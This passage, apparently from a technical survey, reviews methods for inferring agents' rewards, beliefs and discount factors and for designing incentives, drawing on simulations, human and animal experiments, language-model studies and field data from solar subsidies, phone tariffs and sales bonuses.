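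The method was tested on a 6 × 6 grid where a defender places decoy rewards to distract an attacker. An ordinary optimal solution set the two decoy rewards at 1.946 and 1.774, while the robust solution set them at 2.122 and 1.869, about 7 percent more in total. Both gave the defender an expected payoff of 0.433 if the attacker chose a best response and broke ties in the defender's favour. If the attacker could choose any response within 0.001 of its best, the defender's worst-case payoff was 0.107 with the ordinary solution and 0.379 with the robust one.

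This method assumes the designer knows P and γ, but the margin can cover some errors in γ. An agent with γ = 0.90 values a bonus of 2.87 after ten steps as much as an agent with γ = 0.95 values a bonus of 1.67 after the same delay. A designer who assumes γ = 0.95 can therefore treat the error as if the agent misperceived the bonus by 1.20. This does not work if the agent's own rewards are also delayed, because an error in γ then changes their value too.

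### Adjusting the incentive after each response

If the same job comes up repeatedly, the designer can find the right bonus by trial and error. Suppose the designer knows that the smallest bonus the agent will accept is between 1 and 5. Six offers, each halving the range, will find this minimum to within 0.1, provided that the agent answers honestly and without noise. As long as the job stays the same, the designer does not need to know how much of the minimum is due to impatience, doubt or a liking for the immediate payoff. It would have to start again for a job with a different delay.

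In *Incentive Decision Processes*, Reddi and Brunskill (2012) work out how to make such offers at the lowest total cost. In one of their examples, a landlord who pays for heating offers a tenant money to choose a lower temperature. The tenant accepts if the offer exceeds a fixed minimum that the landlord does not know. If there is only one alternative temperature, each answer narrows the range that could contain the minimum, and the landlord needs to track only the two ends of that range. With K possible payments, there are at most about K² such ranges, so a computer can quickly find the best sequence of offers.

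The exact problem grows quickly with the number N of alternatives. Reddi and Brunskill therefore propose a faster method that finds the minimum payment for one alternative before it considers the next. They prove that its expected cost exceeds the lowest possible by at most

Σ_k (δ_k − δ_1) + N(c_default − c_1)

Here δ_k is the kth smallest payment, and c_default and c_1 are the designer's costs for the agent's usual action and for the lowest-cost alternative. This limit does not depend on the number of rounds. In one of the paper's simulations, with three alternatives and five payments from 0.2 to 1, the limit is 7, and each round of the usual action costs the designer 2.

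In that simulation, the faster method did as well as the optimal one. A designer that first found the agent's minimum for every alternative and then kept offering the best one did badly when there were few rounds, because it spent too many of them on diagnosis. A designer that minimised only the immediate cost did well over few rounds but fell behind over many.

Reddi and Brunskill's agent considers only the present round. It can still be patient within a round, so a designer could treat the whole ten-step job as one round and the smallest acceptable bonus as the unknown minimum. The agent must still ignore later offers, because Reddi and Brunskill prove that an agent that considers them could gain by lying.

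### Agents that learn or look ahead

*When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) considers an agent that is still learning how rewarding its actions are, and so may not know the smallest payment that would get it to take a given action. In each round, the designer offers a payment for every action and sees only which action the agent takes and what the designer earns from it. The designer estimates how much the agent prefers each action to the others by looking for the values that come closest to making all the agent's past choices optimal. In some rounds, it offers random payments to learn more. In the rest, it offers its estimate of the smallest sufficient payment, plus an allowance for error that shrinks over time.

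The designer cannot learn the agent's preferences before the agent does. The proof therefore assumes that the agent's chance of choosing the wrong action in round t is roughly proportional to 1/√t. Under this assumption, the designer's regret, measured against a designer who knew everything from the start, grows slightly faster than T^(11/12) over T rounds.

Dogan and colleagues simulated a power company that pays the operator of a network of batteries to reserve capacity. The average loss fell as the contract became longer, but learning was slow. With their settings, after 40,000 hourly sessions, or more than four years, the company would still offer random payments about a fifth of the time. They acknowledge that the designer cannot stop the agent from misrepresenting its preferences.

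*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) allows for an agent that looks ahead and whose discount factor the designer does not know. The agent has a private type, such as its current circumstances, that changes at random each round. It reports this type to the designer, truthfully or not, and the designer announces in advance how it will respond to each report. To make lying less worthwhile, the designer delays its use of the agent's answers, as in the work of Haghtalab and colleagues. It then infers each type's preferences through a series of tests similar to a binary search. The regret grows roughly as √T.

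They also report growth rates for several earlier methods of learning contracts by trial and error. For each rate, the table shows how many times as many rounds the designer needs to halve its average loss per round, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Regret over T rounds | Increase in rounds that halves the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear contracts with two possible outcomes | √T | 4 times |
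| General contracts, if the designer sees the agent's actions | T^(2/3) | 8 times |
| General contracts, each treated as a separate option to try | T^(1−d), where d is small | About a million times if d = 0.05 |
| Agent still learning its rewards (Dogan and colleagues) | Just above T^(11/12) | Over 4,000 times |
| Forward-looking agent that reports its type (Wu, Zhong and Yang) | √T | 4 times |

The agents in the last two rows choose from the same set of actions in every round, and their choices affect later rounds only through the designer's later offers. The designer therefore has no transition model to estimate. An agent whose actions have lasting effects, such as a worker who gains experience, might respond differently to the same payment each time.

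### Steering agents while they learn

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) allows actions to have lasting effects. The agents play a game with several states and gradually change their policies in response to the rewards they get. The designer adds payments to steer them towards a desired outcome and has only one attempt, because it cannot reset what the agents have learned.

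The designer knows the game, including its transition probabilities and the agents' own rewards. It does not know the learning rule the agents use to adjust their policies, but it has a finite list of rules that includes the right one. The rules depend only on the agents' present policies and rewards, so the agents do not anticipate later payments. The agents add up their rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting, so the designer does not need to estimate γ.

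In one experiment, two agents could each hunt or gather. Each got 5 if both hunted and 2 if both gathered. If only one hunted, it got nothing and the other got 4. Without payments, the agents often ended up gathering. The designer did not know whether they were slow learners (with an average learning rate of 0.7) or fast learners (1.0). The table shows how often each strategy brought them close enough to the best outcome within 500 rounds of learning, and what it cost.

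| Designer's strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Adapts to the agents' behaviour | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

As in the job example, a wrong assumption led to either failure or overpayment, depending on the direction of the error. The adaptive strategy mostly avoided both problems, but it still failed with 13 percent of the slow learners.

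Finding the best adaptive strategy takes too much computation when the list of possible rules is long, so Huang and colleagues have the designer spend the first few rounds identifying the rule and then steer the agents as if that answer were certain. If for any two rules there is a payment under which they predict clearly different behaviour, the number of rounds needed to identify the rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

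A test of this approach used ten agents, some of which might be greedy, learning more slowly when payments were high and so collecting more money. Each agent could be one of three types, which gives 59,049 combinations. Payments chosen to reveal the types identified them almost perfectly after 30 rounds, while random payments took more than 300. Small payments would not have worked, because below a certain amount the greedy agents behave exactly like the others.

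## Experiments on simulated agents, people, animals and language models

An experimenter who builds a simulated agent knows its rewards, believed transition model and discount factor, and can check every estimate against them. But the simulated agent usually makes choices the way the estimator assumes. A good result therefore shows that the estimator works when its model of the agent is right, but not whether that model fits other agents. With people and animals, nobody knows what they actually believe or what their discount factor is. However, the experimenter can give them a goal, so that their rewards are known, which isn't the case in ordinary observation.

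### Fitting rewards and beliefs together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, treat three things as unknown: the agent's reward function R, its believed transition model P_agent and the true transition probabilities P_true. They look for the combination that makes the recorded behaviour most likely, by maximising

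Σ [ln p_a(s) + ln P_true(s, a, s′)]

The sum runs over every recorded step in which action a led from s to s′. The logit choice probability p_a(s) depends on R and P_agent, while the second term depends only on P_true. The observer must already know γ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Make a first estimate of the transition probabilities from the recorded transitions.
2. Solve the agent's planning problem for the current guesses, which gives a probability for every action.
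3. Calculate how a small change in each reward or transition parameter would alter the likelihood of the records.
4. Move all the parameters a little in the direction that raises the likelihood, and return to step 2.

If the agent's beliefs are correct, its choices can fill gaps in the records. In the job example, suppose the observer knows that γ is 0.95, the immediate payoff is worth 1 and the bonus is 2, and sees a noisy agent take the job 42.5 percent of the time. The log-odds are −0.30, so the agent must value the bonus at 0.70, which means it expects the job to survive each step with probability 0.947. If the agent is right, this is also the true probability, and the observer has learned it without seeing how any job turns out.

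Herman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated traveller crossing a landscape taken from satellite images. Moves succeeded 80 percent of the time on open ground but only 30 percent in forest, so the traveller had to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer routes around them. The algorithm had to learn 45 transition parameters as well as the rewards. With few recorded routes, it estimated the transition probabilities and the traveller's policy more accurately than two methods that estimated the transition probabilities from the recorded moves alone. It also outperformed those methods when the researchers applied the learned rewards and transitions to a second landscape.

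In these tests the traveller knew the true transition probabilities, and the algorithm assumed this. The experiment therefore shows that choices can help to estimate P_true. The mathematics allows P_agent and P_true to differ, but the experiment didn't test whether the algorithm can detect a mistaken belief.

If an agent's transition model may differ from the true dynamics, the likelihood alone cannot distinguish a high reward from false optimism about where an action leads, as *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. The usual remedy is a prior that makes some rewards or beliefs more plausible than others. The prior settles whatever the data leave open, so one that favours accurate beliefs will tend to make an agent with false beliefs look like one with unusual preferences.

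*Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) does without a transition model and fits the values of the agent's actions directly, as a weighted sum of known features of each state and action. In three test domains, one of them blackjack, its algorithms approached or beat most of the methods that were given the dynamics. The fitted values may be enough to imitate the agent, but a designer who wants to attach a bonus to a later state needs to know how likely the agent thinks it is to get there, and the fitted values do not contain that information.

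### Agents that see only part of the state

An agent that cannot see the whole state has to guess the rest, and a wrong model of the world will distort its guesses as well as its plans. Inverse rational control is a family of methods for estimating such an agent's rewards together with its assumptions about the world. The methods treat the agent as acting sensibly on those assumptions, which may be false.

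Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears in each box and vanishes again at random. The colour of the box gives an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside, and the animal has to press a button to find out. Food is worth 1, a press costs 0.3 and each of the two steps between the boxes costs 0.2. The simulated animal understood the structure of the task but had the numbers wrong:

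| Chance per step | Truth, box 1 | Belief, box 1 | Truth, box 2 | Belief, box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food appears | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food vanishes | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

These errors make the animal overestimate the chance of new food at first and underestimate it later. Three steps after emptying box 1, without looking at the colour, it puts the chance at 44 percent, when the true figure is 37 percent. After a long absence, it puts the chance at 67 percent, when the true figure is 75 percent.

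The observer sees the colours, the animal's position and its actions, but not its changing beliefs. The method therefore uses its current estimate of the animal's assumptions and costs to calculate how probable each possible belief was at every moment. It then adjusts the estimate to make the actions more likely given those beliefs, and repeats both steps until there is no further improvement. The method did not estimate the discount factor.

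The method approximately recovered the assumptions and costs from 5,000 time steps. The estimated animal expected food to appear more often and vanish less often than the original, and a higher estimated cost of pressing the button made up for the difference. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second animal with the estimated values, it behaved almost exactly like the first. It chose each action about as often, divided its time between the locations in the same way and left similar gaps between presses.

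A close match in behaviour is thus weak evidence that the separate estimates are right. If a designer told both animals the true rates at which food appears and vanishes, their beliefs would agree, but the second animal would still have the higher cost and would press less often. The designer would overestimate the cost of pressing and underestimate how much the information helps.

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the approach to continuous movement. Their simulated agent sees a "firefly" flash briefly on the ground and has to steer to where it was, judging its own speed from the flow of the scene. Solving the planning problem again for every guess about the agent's parameters would take too long, so they trained one neural network that takes the guess as an input and acts well for any of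 them. Because the observer can't see the agent's noisy perceptions, the method simulates 50 possible sequences of them and averages over the results.

With 500 trips of about 5 to 15 steps each, the estimates closely matched the agent's true parameters, and more trips brought the best-fitting values closer still. 500 trips is a realistic amount of data because participants in such experiments repeat the task hundreds of times. Kwon and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.99 when they trained the network, so this experiment did not test the method on an agent whose discount factor is unknown.

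### Estimating the discount factor

Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, take the opposite approach. They assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities and estimate γ together with the rewards. In their model, the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of its discounted reward,

exp Σ_t γᵗR(s_t)

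and the algorithm adjusts R and γ step by step to make the recorded paths more likely.

On a 5 × 5 grid where moves succeeded 70 percent of the time, the estimate of γ was generally within 0.02 of the truth if few squares had rewards, and within 0.03 if many did. In one case with many rewards and a true γ of 0.80, the estimate was 0.79 from 150 paths and 0.80 from 240. On a grid of 121 squares, the algorithm estimated a γ of 0.45 correctly and overestimated another by 0.01.

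This does not contradict the theorem that any discount factor fits, because that theorem lets rewards depend on actions, whereas Giwa and Lee's rewards depend only on the state. With 25 squares and five actions, a noisy agent's choice probabilities give the observer 100 independent numbers, which is more than enough to fit 25 rewards and γ. If each action could have its own reward in every square, there would be more unknowns than independent numbers.

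The accuracy is also unlikely to carry over to every environment, because the recorded paths came from agents following an optimal policy, and the same policy is often optimal for a range of discount factors. Even an error of 0.02 matters for a distant bonus. If γ is 0.95 and the designer estimates 0.93, the designer offers 2.07 for the ten-step job instead of 1.67.

Comparing several agents may help if they want the same things and differ only in patience. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) estimates one reward function for a group of agents and a separate discount factor for each. The results for a small test environment with three agents were as follows:

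| Agent | True γ, optimal agents | Estimate | True γ, noisy agents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least patient | 0 to 0.43 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Middle | 0.43 to 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Most patient | 0.87 to 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The optimal agents have ranges because any γ within the range leads to the same behaviour. In both groups the method ranked the agents correctly but got several values badly wrong. A designer could use the ranking to decide which agents to pay early and which to offer a deferred bonus, but not to decide how large the bonus should be. With an immediate payoff of 1, the ten-step job requires a bonus of 7.28 if γ is 0.82 and 1,024 if γ is 0.50.

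All these methods assume exponential discounting. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, allow any discount function, and interpret it as the probability that a reward will still be available after a given time. A constant, known risk of losing the reward gives exponential discounting. If the risk is constant but the agent is unsure how large it is, the average over the possible risks can take a hyperbolic form:

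weight of a reward after time t = 1/(1 + t/b)ᵃ

The numbers a and b describe the agent's uncertainty about the risk. Its initial estimate of the risk is a/b per step, or 10 percent when a = 2 and b = 20. With these values, the agent gives a reward ten steps away a weight of 0.44, and the smallest bonus it accepts for the ten-step job in the example is 2.25. For a twenty-step job, its minimum is 4.00, whereas an exponential agent with the same ten-step minimum would require 5.06.

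Such an agent prefers a payoff of 1 now to a bonus of 2 in ten steps, but prefers the bonus if both are delayed by another twenty steps. A present-biased agent does the same, but changes its mind once the twenty steps have passed. If the uncertain agent gets through those steps without losing the reward, it lowers its estimate of the risk to 5 percent and still prefers the bonus. A trusted guarantee would also distinguish the two. It would lower the uncertain agent's minimum bonus to 1 at any delay, because the risk of losing the reward is the only reason it discounts.

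Schultheis and colleagues derive the equation that an optimal policy must satisfy under any such discount function, and solve it by training a neural network on randomly chosen states and times. They then infer the parameters of an agent's discount function from its decisions, and report that this worked on two simulated problems. The observer has to choose the family of curves first, and that choice can matter a great deal. For example, Skalse and Abate also list "bounded planning", in which rewards count in full up to some number of steps and not at all afterwards, so an agent that plans five steps ahead will not take the ten-step job for any bonus.

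### Planting a wrong model of the agent

Some experimenters deliberately give the estimator a false assumption and measure the resulting error. In one of Giwa and Lee's examples, an agent with a γ of 0.35 could obtain a reward of 1 nearby or 10 further away, and chose the 1. They ran a standard method that assumed a γ of 0.9. It estimated the rewards at −0.1 and 9.9, and a planner using these estimates chose the larger one. The fitted model thus failed to reproduce the behaviour it was fitted to. An observer who makes this check will notice that something is wrong but may not know what it is.

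In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) simulated a user who moved around a grid with four buttons but was mistaken about what they did. Pressing "left", for example, might move the user down. A standard method, which assumed the user knew what the buttons did, inferred the wrong goals. Given a good estimate of the user's beliefs, the same method inferred the goals accurately. A version of Herman and colleagues' approach, which had to infer goals and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the method that learned the beliefs first.

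In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano and colleagues (2021) studied a related error, in which the agent acts under one set of transition probabilities and a learner uses the inferred rewards under another. They proved an upper limit on the learner's loss that grows with the distance between the two sets. To make the learner more robust, they trained it against an opponent that sometimes interferes with its actions. In simulations, this learner performed better under the mismatch than a standard one. Their agent was not mistaken about its environment, so the results apply more directly to changes of environment than to false beliefs.

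Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. An observer who wrongly assumed these agents were rational apart from random errors sometimes inferred their rewards less accurately than one who ignored their behaviour and kept to prior guesses. But an observer who knew the bias could learn more from a biased agent than from a rational one. This can happen because a biased agent may act differently under rewards that would all lead a rational agent to the same action.

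Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that tiny biases in the human model, if chosen by an adversary, can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. This agrees with Skalse and Abate's theorems on small errors in γ and P. They also identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model, and support this with simulations and human data. A designer can therefore gain from improving an imperfect model, but needs reason to think that the remaining errors are not the kind an adversary would choose.

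### Learning what people believe from tasks with known goals

Reddy and colleagues' method for learning beliefs, inverse soft Q-learning, takes the rewards as known and infers the person's believed transition model, the reverse of the usual approach. The experimenter gives the person several tasks with rewards R_i and looks for the single transition model that best explains the person's actions on all of them. The experimenter also knows the true dynamics and γ.

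For each task i, the method keeps a table or neural network of action values Q_i. The values have to predict the actions the person took, through the logit formula, and they have to be consistent with what the person believes. The second condition is that the following quantity should be zero for every state and action:

δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Σ_s′ P_agent(s, a, s′) [R_i(s, a, s′) + γV_i(s′)]

Here V_i(s′) is the value of the next state, which follows from Q_i. The method then adjusts the action values and P_agent to minimise

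−Σ ln p_a(s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s, a)²

The first sum penalises action values that make the observed actions unlikely, and the second penalises action values that do not follow from the believed transition model. The constant ρ sets the balance between them. Each task has its own action values, but P_agent is the same for all tasks.

Watching a person do one task is not enough to infer what they believe each button does. If they always want to reach the same square, a model in which every button leads there explains whatever they press. Each additional target makes that explanation harder to sustain. Reddy and colleagues add an optional restriction that the person may be wrong about which button does what, but expects each press to have an effect that some button really has. They report that their method could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that finding the right beliefs then usually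 becomes too difficult.

In simulations on a 7 × 7 grid with 1,000 demonstrations per task, the estimated beliefs did become more accurate as the number of tasks rose. The method worked better when the user confused the buttons in the same way on every square than when the confusion varied from square to square. The optional restriction helped in the first case and had mixed effects in the second.

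In another simulation, the user steered an object with momentum as if it had none, and overshot the target or circled around it. The method correctly found that the user ignored inertia and expected the controls to set speed instead of acceleration. It estimated only eight numbers, from 49 tasks.

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a task with a known goal. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with help, in an order that varied between participants. The unaided rounds provided five demonstrations for each site.

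The method evaluated 100 random versions of the game's physics, which differed in seven settings such as engine power. Game speed mattered far more than the other settings, and the players' actions made the most sense in a game slower than the real one. They behaved as though they underestimated gravity, and often crashed.

A computer helped by translating each player's commands. It used the estimated beliefs to calculate where the player expected the lander to go next, then chose the action that would bring the lander closest to that point. This did not require information about which landing site the player was aiming for. Because some people played the assisted rounds first, the computer used beliefs estimated from earlier participants. Reddy and colleagues checked afterwards that each player's own data led to the same estimate.

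Players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with help (p < 0.0001 for both). They also rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
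| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The first row supports the assumption that the experimenters knew what the players wanted, since even the unaided players understood the goal. The experiment also shows that people's actions can fit an inaccurate model of the physics better than the true one.

It is less clear that the players held the beliefs the method attributed to them. With help, the lander moved 30 percent more slowly and players changed controls 84 times a minute instead of 18. A slower game is easier for anyone with limited reaction time, whatever they believe about gravity. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. Asking players to predict where the lander would be a second later could have helped separate these explanations.

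A designer could correct a mistaken belief by teaching the physics, but this would not speed up anyone's reactions. A larger prize for landing might do little in either case, because the players already wanted to land. The study did not vary the prize and treated γ as known, so it offers no direct evidence about incentives.

Anna Rafferty and colleagues used a similar approach in teaching. They inferred students' mistaken beliefs from their actions in educational games, then gave each student hints based on those beliefs. Choosing from a fixed list of possible misunderstandings makes the inference easier, but the method fails if a student's misunderstanding is not on the list.

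### Animals and dated rewards

Neuroscientists use both the two-box task and the firefly task with animals, but Wu and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues tested their estimators only on simulated animals, and present this as a first step. An estimator needs such a test because a real animal's beliefs are not available to compare with the estimates. Passing the test does not show that a real animal plans consistently with any one model of the task.

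In brain-machine interface experiments, a monkey moves a cursor through its brain activity alone and gets a reward for reaching a target, so the experimenter knows both the goal and the true effect of every command. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, estimated how the monkeys expected the cursor to respond. The mismatch between this expectation and how the cursor actually responded explained roughly 65 percent of the movement errors. As in the Lunar Lander study, many actions that looked like mistakes made sense under a different model of the controls. However, the estimates came from recordings of brain activity, which a designer who only watches an agent act does not have.

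Laboratory studies of patience use simpler tasks. The experimenter offers a smaller reward now or a larger one later, and changes one of them until the person or animal is nearly indifferent. The indifference point gives γ if the reward is worth as much later as it is now and the subject is sure it will come. Schultheis and colleagues note that most such studies treat each trial as a separate decision. These studies therefore measure how an agent trades amount against delay, but not how it plans a sequence of actions, which a designer needs to predict.

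### Language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between sums of money at different times. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o followed a hyperbolic curve more closely than an exponential one. A designer who fitted a single discount factor γ to its answers would therefore get a value that depended on the delays in the questions.

The language of the question also affects how patient a language model's answers are. Goli and Singh (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, found that GPT-3.5 chose the earlier reward almost regardless of the amounts. GPT-4 took the amounts into account but still discounted the future more steeply than people do. The models were more patient in languages whose grammar marks the future less strongly, such as German and Mandarin, than in languages that mark it strongly. The payoffs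 were the same in every language, so a fixed discount factor cannot explain the difference. These models are several generations old, and their successors may answer differently.

A language model receives no money and does not wait when it answers a hypothetical question about payments, so its answer may not reflect its own patience. The answer may reflect what a typical person would choose, expected inflation, or the chance that the later payment never arrives. An experimenter could test these explanations separately by stating that the payment is certain or by asking about points in a task instead of dollars. Changing the order of the options and the units of time would show how much the estimate depends on the wording.

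A designer also needs to know whether the model acts on its stated preferences. One could test this by varying the bonus and the delay in a simulated version of the ten-step job, where the model has to carry out every step. If its stated choices imply a γ of 0.90 but it takes the job for a bonus of 1.67, they are a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent. The test is easy to repeat, because the experimenter can restart the model before each offer and collect hundreds of choices made with no memory of earlier ones.

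Language models also accept goals in words, so an experimenter could in principle use the method of Richens and colleagues to recover a language model's believed transition model. However, the model may not pursue long compound goals competently enough for the method's bounds to apply.

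## Field studies of incentives and estimated time preferences

Researchers can test field estimates of discount factors only indirectly, either by looking for other explanations of the same choices or by setting an incentive based on the estimates and seeing whether people respond as predicted. The best-known estimates come from studies of a solar subsidy, a phone tariff and a sales bonus, each of which made people weigh something now against money later.

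### Solar panels in Flanders

Between 2006 and 2012, the government of Flanders, in northern Belgium, encouraged households to install solar panels, mostly by promising them future payments. A household got a certificate for every megawatt-hour its panels produced, and could sell it to the local network operator at a guaranteed price. At first, the price was €450 for 20 years. The government then cut it many times for new buyers, usually announcing the cut a few months ahead. By the end of 2012, it promised new buyers only €90 for 10 years.

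De Groote and Verboven (2018), in *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, used these cuts to estimate how much households valued the later payments. The exclusion restriction is that the certificate price affects what a household receives in later years but not what it pays at installation. The upfront price of a typical 4-kilowatt system also varied, from €21,700 in May 2009 to €8,800 at the end of 2012.

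In their model, a household without panels decides each month whether to buy or wait, and buying is final. To make this decision, it has to compare buying now with the chance to buy later on terms it does not yet know. De Groote and Verboven avoid having to model what households expected those terms to be. In the logit model, the value of having a choice next month equals the value of buying then, minus the logarithm of the probability of buying then, apart from a constant. The share of households that did buy next month therefore shows how valuable waiting was. If there is only one size of system, this gives

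ln[s/(1 − s)] − γ ln s′ = c − α(p − γp′) + error

Here s is the share of households without panels that buy this month, and p is the net price, meaning the upfront price minus all later benefits discounted with γ. The symbols s′ and p′ are the same quantities next month, α measures price sensitivity and c is a constant. If next month's net price is much lower, far fewer households buy this month than next. The full model has five system sizes.

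The equation uses what happened the next month in place of what households expected. This is valid if their expectations were right on average and their mistakes were unrelated to what they knew at the time. The model also treats a euro off the upfront price as equal to a euro of discounted later benefits, so the estimate relies on a formula for the rewards as well as on the exclusion restriction.

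De Groote and Verboven used 44 months of sales to estimate a monthly discount factor of 0.9884, or 0.87 a year. This corresponds to a real interest rate of 15 percent a year (with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points), while the market rate was about 3 percent. At these rates, a household would pay only about 50 cents upfront for later benefits with a market value of one euro. If each step in the job example took a year, the smallest bonus that would match an immediate payoff of 1 would be 4.05 at 15 percent and 1.34 at 3 percent.

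Allowing for differences between 9,182 neighbourhoods hardly changed the estimate, and neither did assuming that only a tenth of households could install panels. Adding a time trend and seasonal effects lowered it to 13.5 percent.

The estimate of 15 percent depends mainly on how households weighed the upfront price against later payments, rather than on how they timed their purchases, even though sales peaked just before each cut. De Groote and Verboven tested this by estimating one discount factor for the later benefits and another for the value of waiting. The first was 0.987 a month, close to the main estimate. The second was 0.43, but with a standard error of 0.35 it was very imprecise.

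The government could borrow at a real rate of about 3 percent, so the promised certificate payments cost it €3.79 billion in present value. To households that discounted at 15 percent, they were worth €1.87 billion. De Groote and Verboven calculate that paying this smaller sum on installation would have led to the same number of sales and saved €1.92 billion, or 51 percent. The 90 percent confidence interval for the saving runs from €1.48 billion to €2.22 billion. The saving is more than €700 per household in Flanders, although only 8.3 percent of households there had installed panels.

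The government never tried this alternative, so the saving is a prediction. But an upfront subsidy works like a lower upfront price, and the data record how households responded as that price fell by more than half. For most of the period, the subsidy would have had to cover 37 to 51 percent of the price of a 4-kilowatt system, on top of existing tax cuts. The prediction would be riskier if the government also replaced the savings on electricity bills with an upfront payment because, as De Groote and Verboven warn, households with badly placed roofs might then install panels that produce little.

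### Phone minutes in China

Yao, Mela and colleagues (2012), in *Determining Consumers’ Discount Rates with Field Studies*, estimated discounting over weeks instead of years. In November 2004, a Chinese mobile phone company that had charged by the minute offered randomly selected customers a new kind of plan. The main sample consists of 284 customers who chose to pay 98 yuan (about $14) a month for 450 minutes, plus 0.40 yuan for each extra minute. Unused minutes expired at the end of the month.

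Customers had no reason to think ahead under the old tariff, where a call did not affect the price of later calls, or in the last few days of a month under the new plan, when the allowance was about to be renewed. Yao and colleagues used these two situations to estimate how much customers valued calls and how sensitive they were to price. The researchers could then estimate γ from behaviour earlier in the month, when each minute used made the customer more likely to have to pay for later calls. The exclusion restriction is that the number of minutes left affects the cost of later calls but not the value of a call today.

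A customer who is sure to exceed the allowance in four weeks will pay 0.40 yuan then for each included minute used today. With a weekly discount factor of 0.995, a typical assumption in such research, that future charge is equivalent to paying 0.39 yuan today. With a factor of 0.90, it is equivalent to only 0.26 yuan, so the customer saves fewer minutes.

Customers used their phones less as they approached the limit and at a steady rate once they had passed it, which suggests they thought ahead to some extent. The estimated weekly discount factor was 0.90, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.97. When Yao and colleagues left out the data from the two situations without a future to consider, the estimate was 0.95 with a standard error of 0.52, too imprecise to reject either 0 or 1.

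The company had not set its prices to maximise revenue, so Yao and colleagues used the model to look for a better plan. They then repeated the search with the discount factor fixed at 0.995, which lowered the estimated price sensitivity by 16 percent. Customers that patient would have saved more minutes than these customers did, so the model could fit the observed behaviour only if customers were less sensitive to the extra charge.

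| | Weekly γ estimated at 0.90 | Weekly γ assumed to be 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended allowance | 400 minutes | 325 minutes |
| Recommended price of an extra minute | 0.36 yuan | 0.38 yuan |
| Gain in revenue predicted by the same model | 1.11% | 0.96% |
| Gain in revenue if γ is really 0.90 | 1.11% | 0.27% |

A company that assumed 0.995 would therefore lose about three quarters of the possible gain. However, this calculation assumes that the estimated model is correct, and no customer was offered either of the recommended plans. It shows how much a company could lose by using the wrong γ, but it is not evidence that 0.90 is right.

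The offer was randomised, but customers chose whether to accept it, so those who accepted may differ from those who kept paying by the minute. Yao and colleagues estimated a similar discount factor, 0.88, for a second group of 83 customers who had chosen a plan with 800 minutes. They also considered whether customers think about a charge when they use the minutes or when they get the bill. If customers thought only about the bill, their usage under the old tariff should have fallen over the month because the bill came closer, but it did not.

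The phone estimate and the solar estimate cannot describe the same general trait. A weekly factor of 0.90 corresponds to an interest rate of over 20,000 percent a year, which makes €1,000 due in a year worth about €4 today. Nobody with that discount factor would buy solar panels for payments spread over 20 years. The solar estimate is equivalent to a weekly factor of 0.997, which is outside the confidence interval from the phone data. The two populations differ, but it is hard to believe that they differ this much. More likely, at least one estimate includes something other than patience, or people discount differently over short periods than over long ones. Yao and colleagues tried adding a separate factor for present bias and found little support for it in their data.

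### Sales bonuses

Employers often pay bonuses for reaching a sales quota, and salespeople have to decide how hard to work long before they know whether they will reach it. *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* (Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir, 2013) uses records from 1999 to 2001 on 348 salespeople at a large American office equipment company. The salespeople earned an average salary of $3,585 a month and a commission of 1.5 percent. They got $1,500 for each of the first three quarters in which they reached the quota and $4,000 for reaching the annual quota, plus an extra 3 percent commission on sales beyond it.

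The exclusion restriction is that, in months when no bonus is due, how close a salesperson is to the quota does not affect that month's pay, so only someone who cares about later pay should respond to it. The last month of the year helps separate the cost of effort from the discount factor γ because there is no later bonus to consider.

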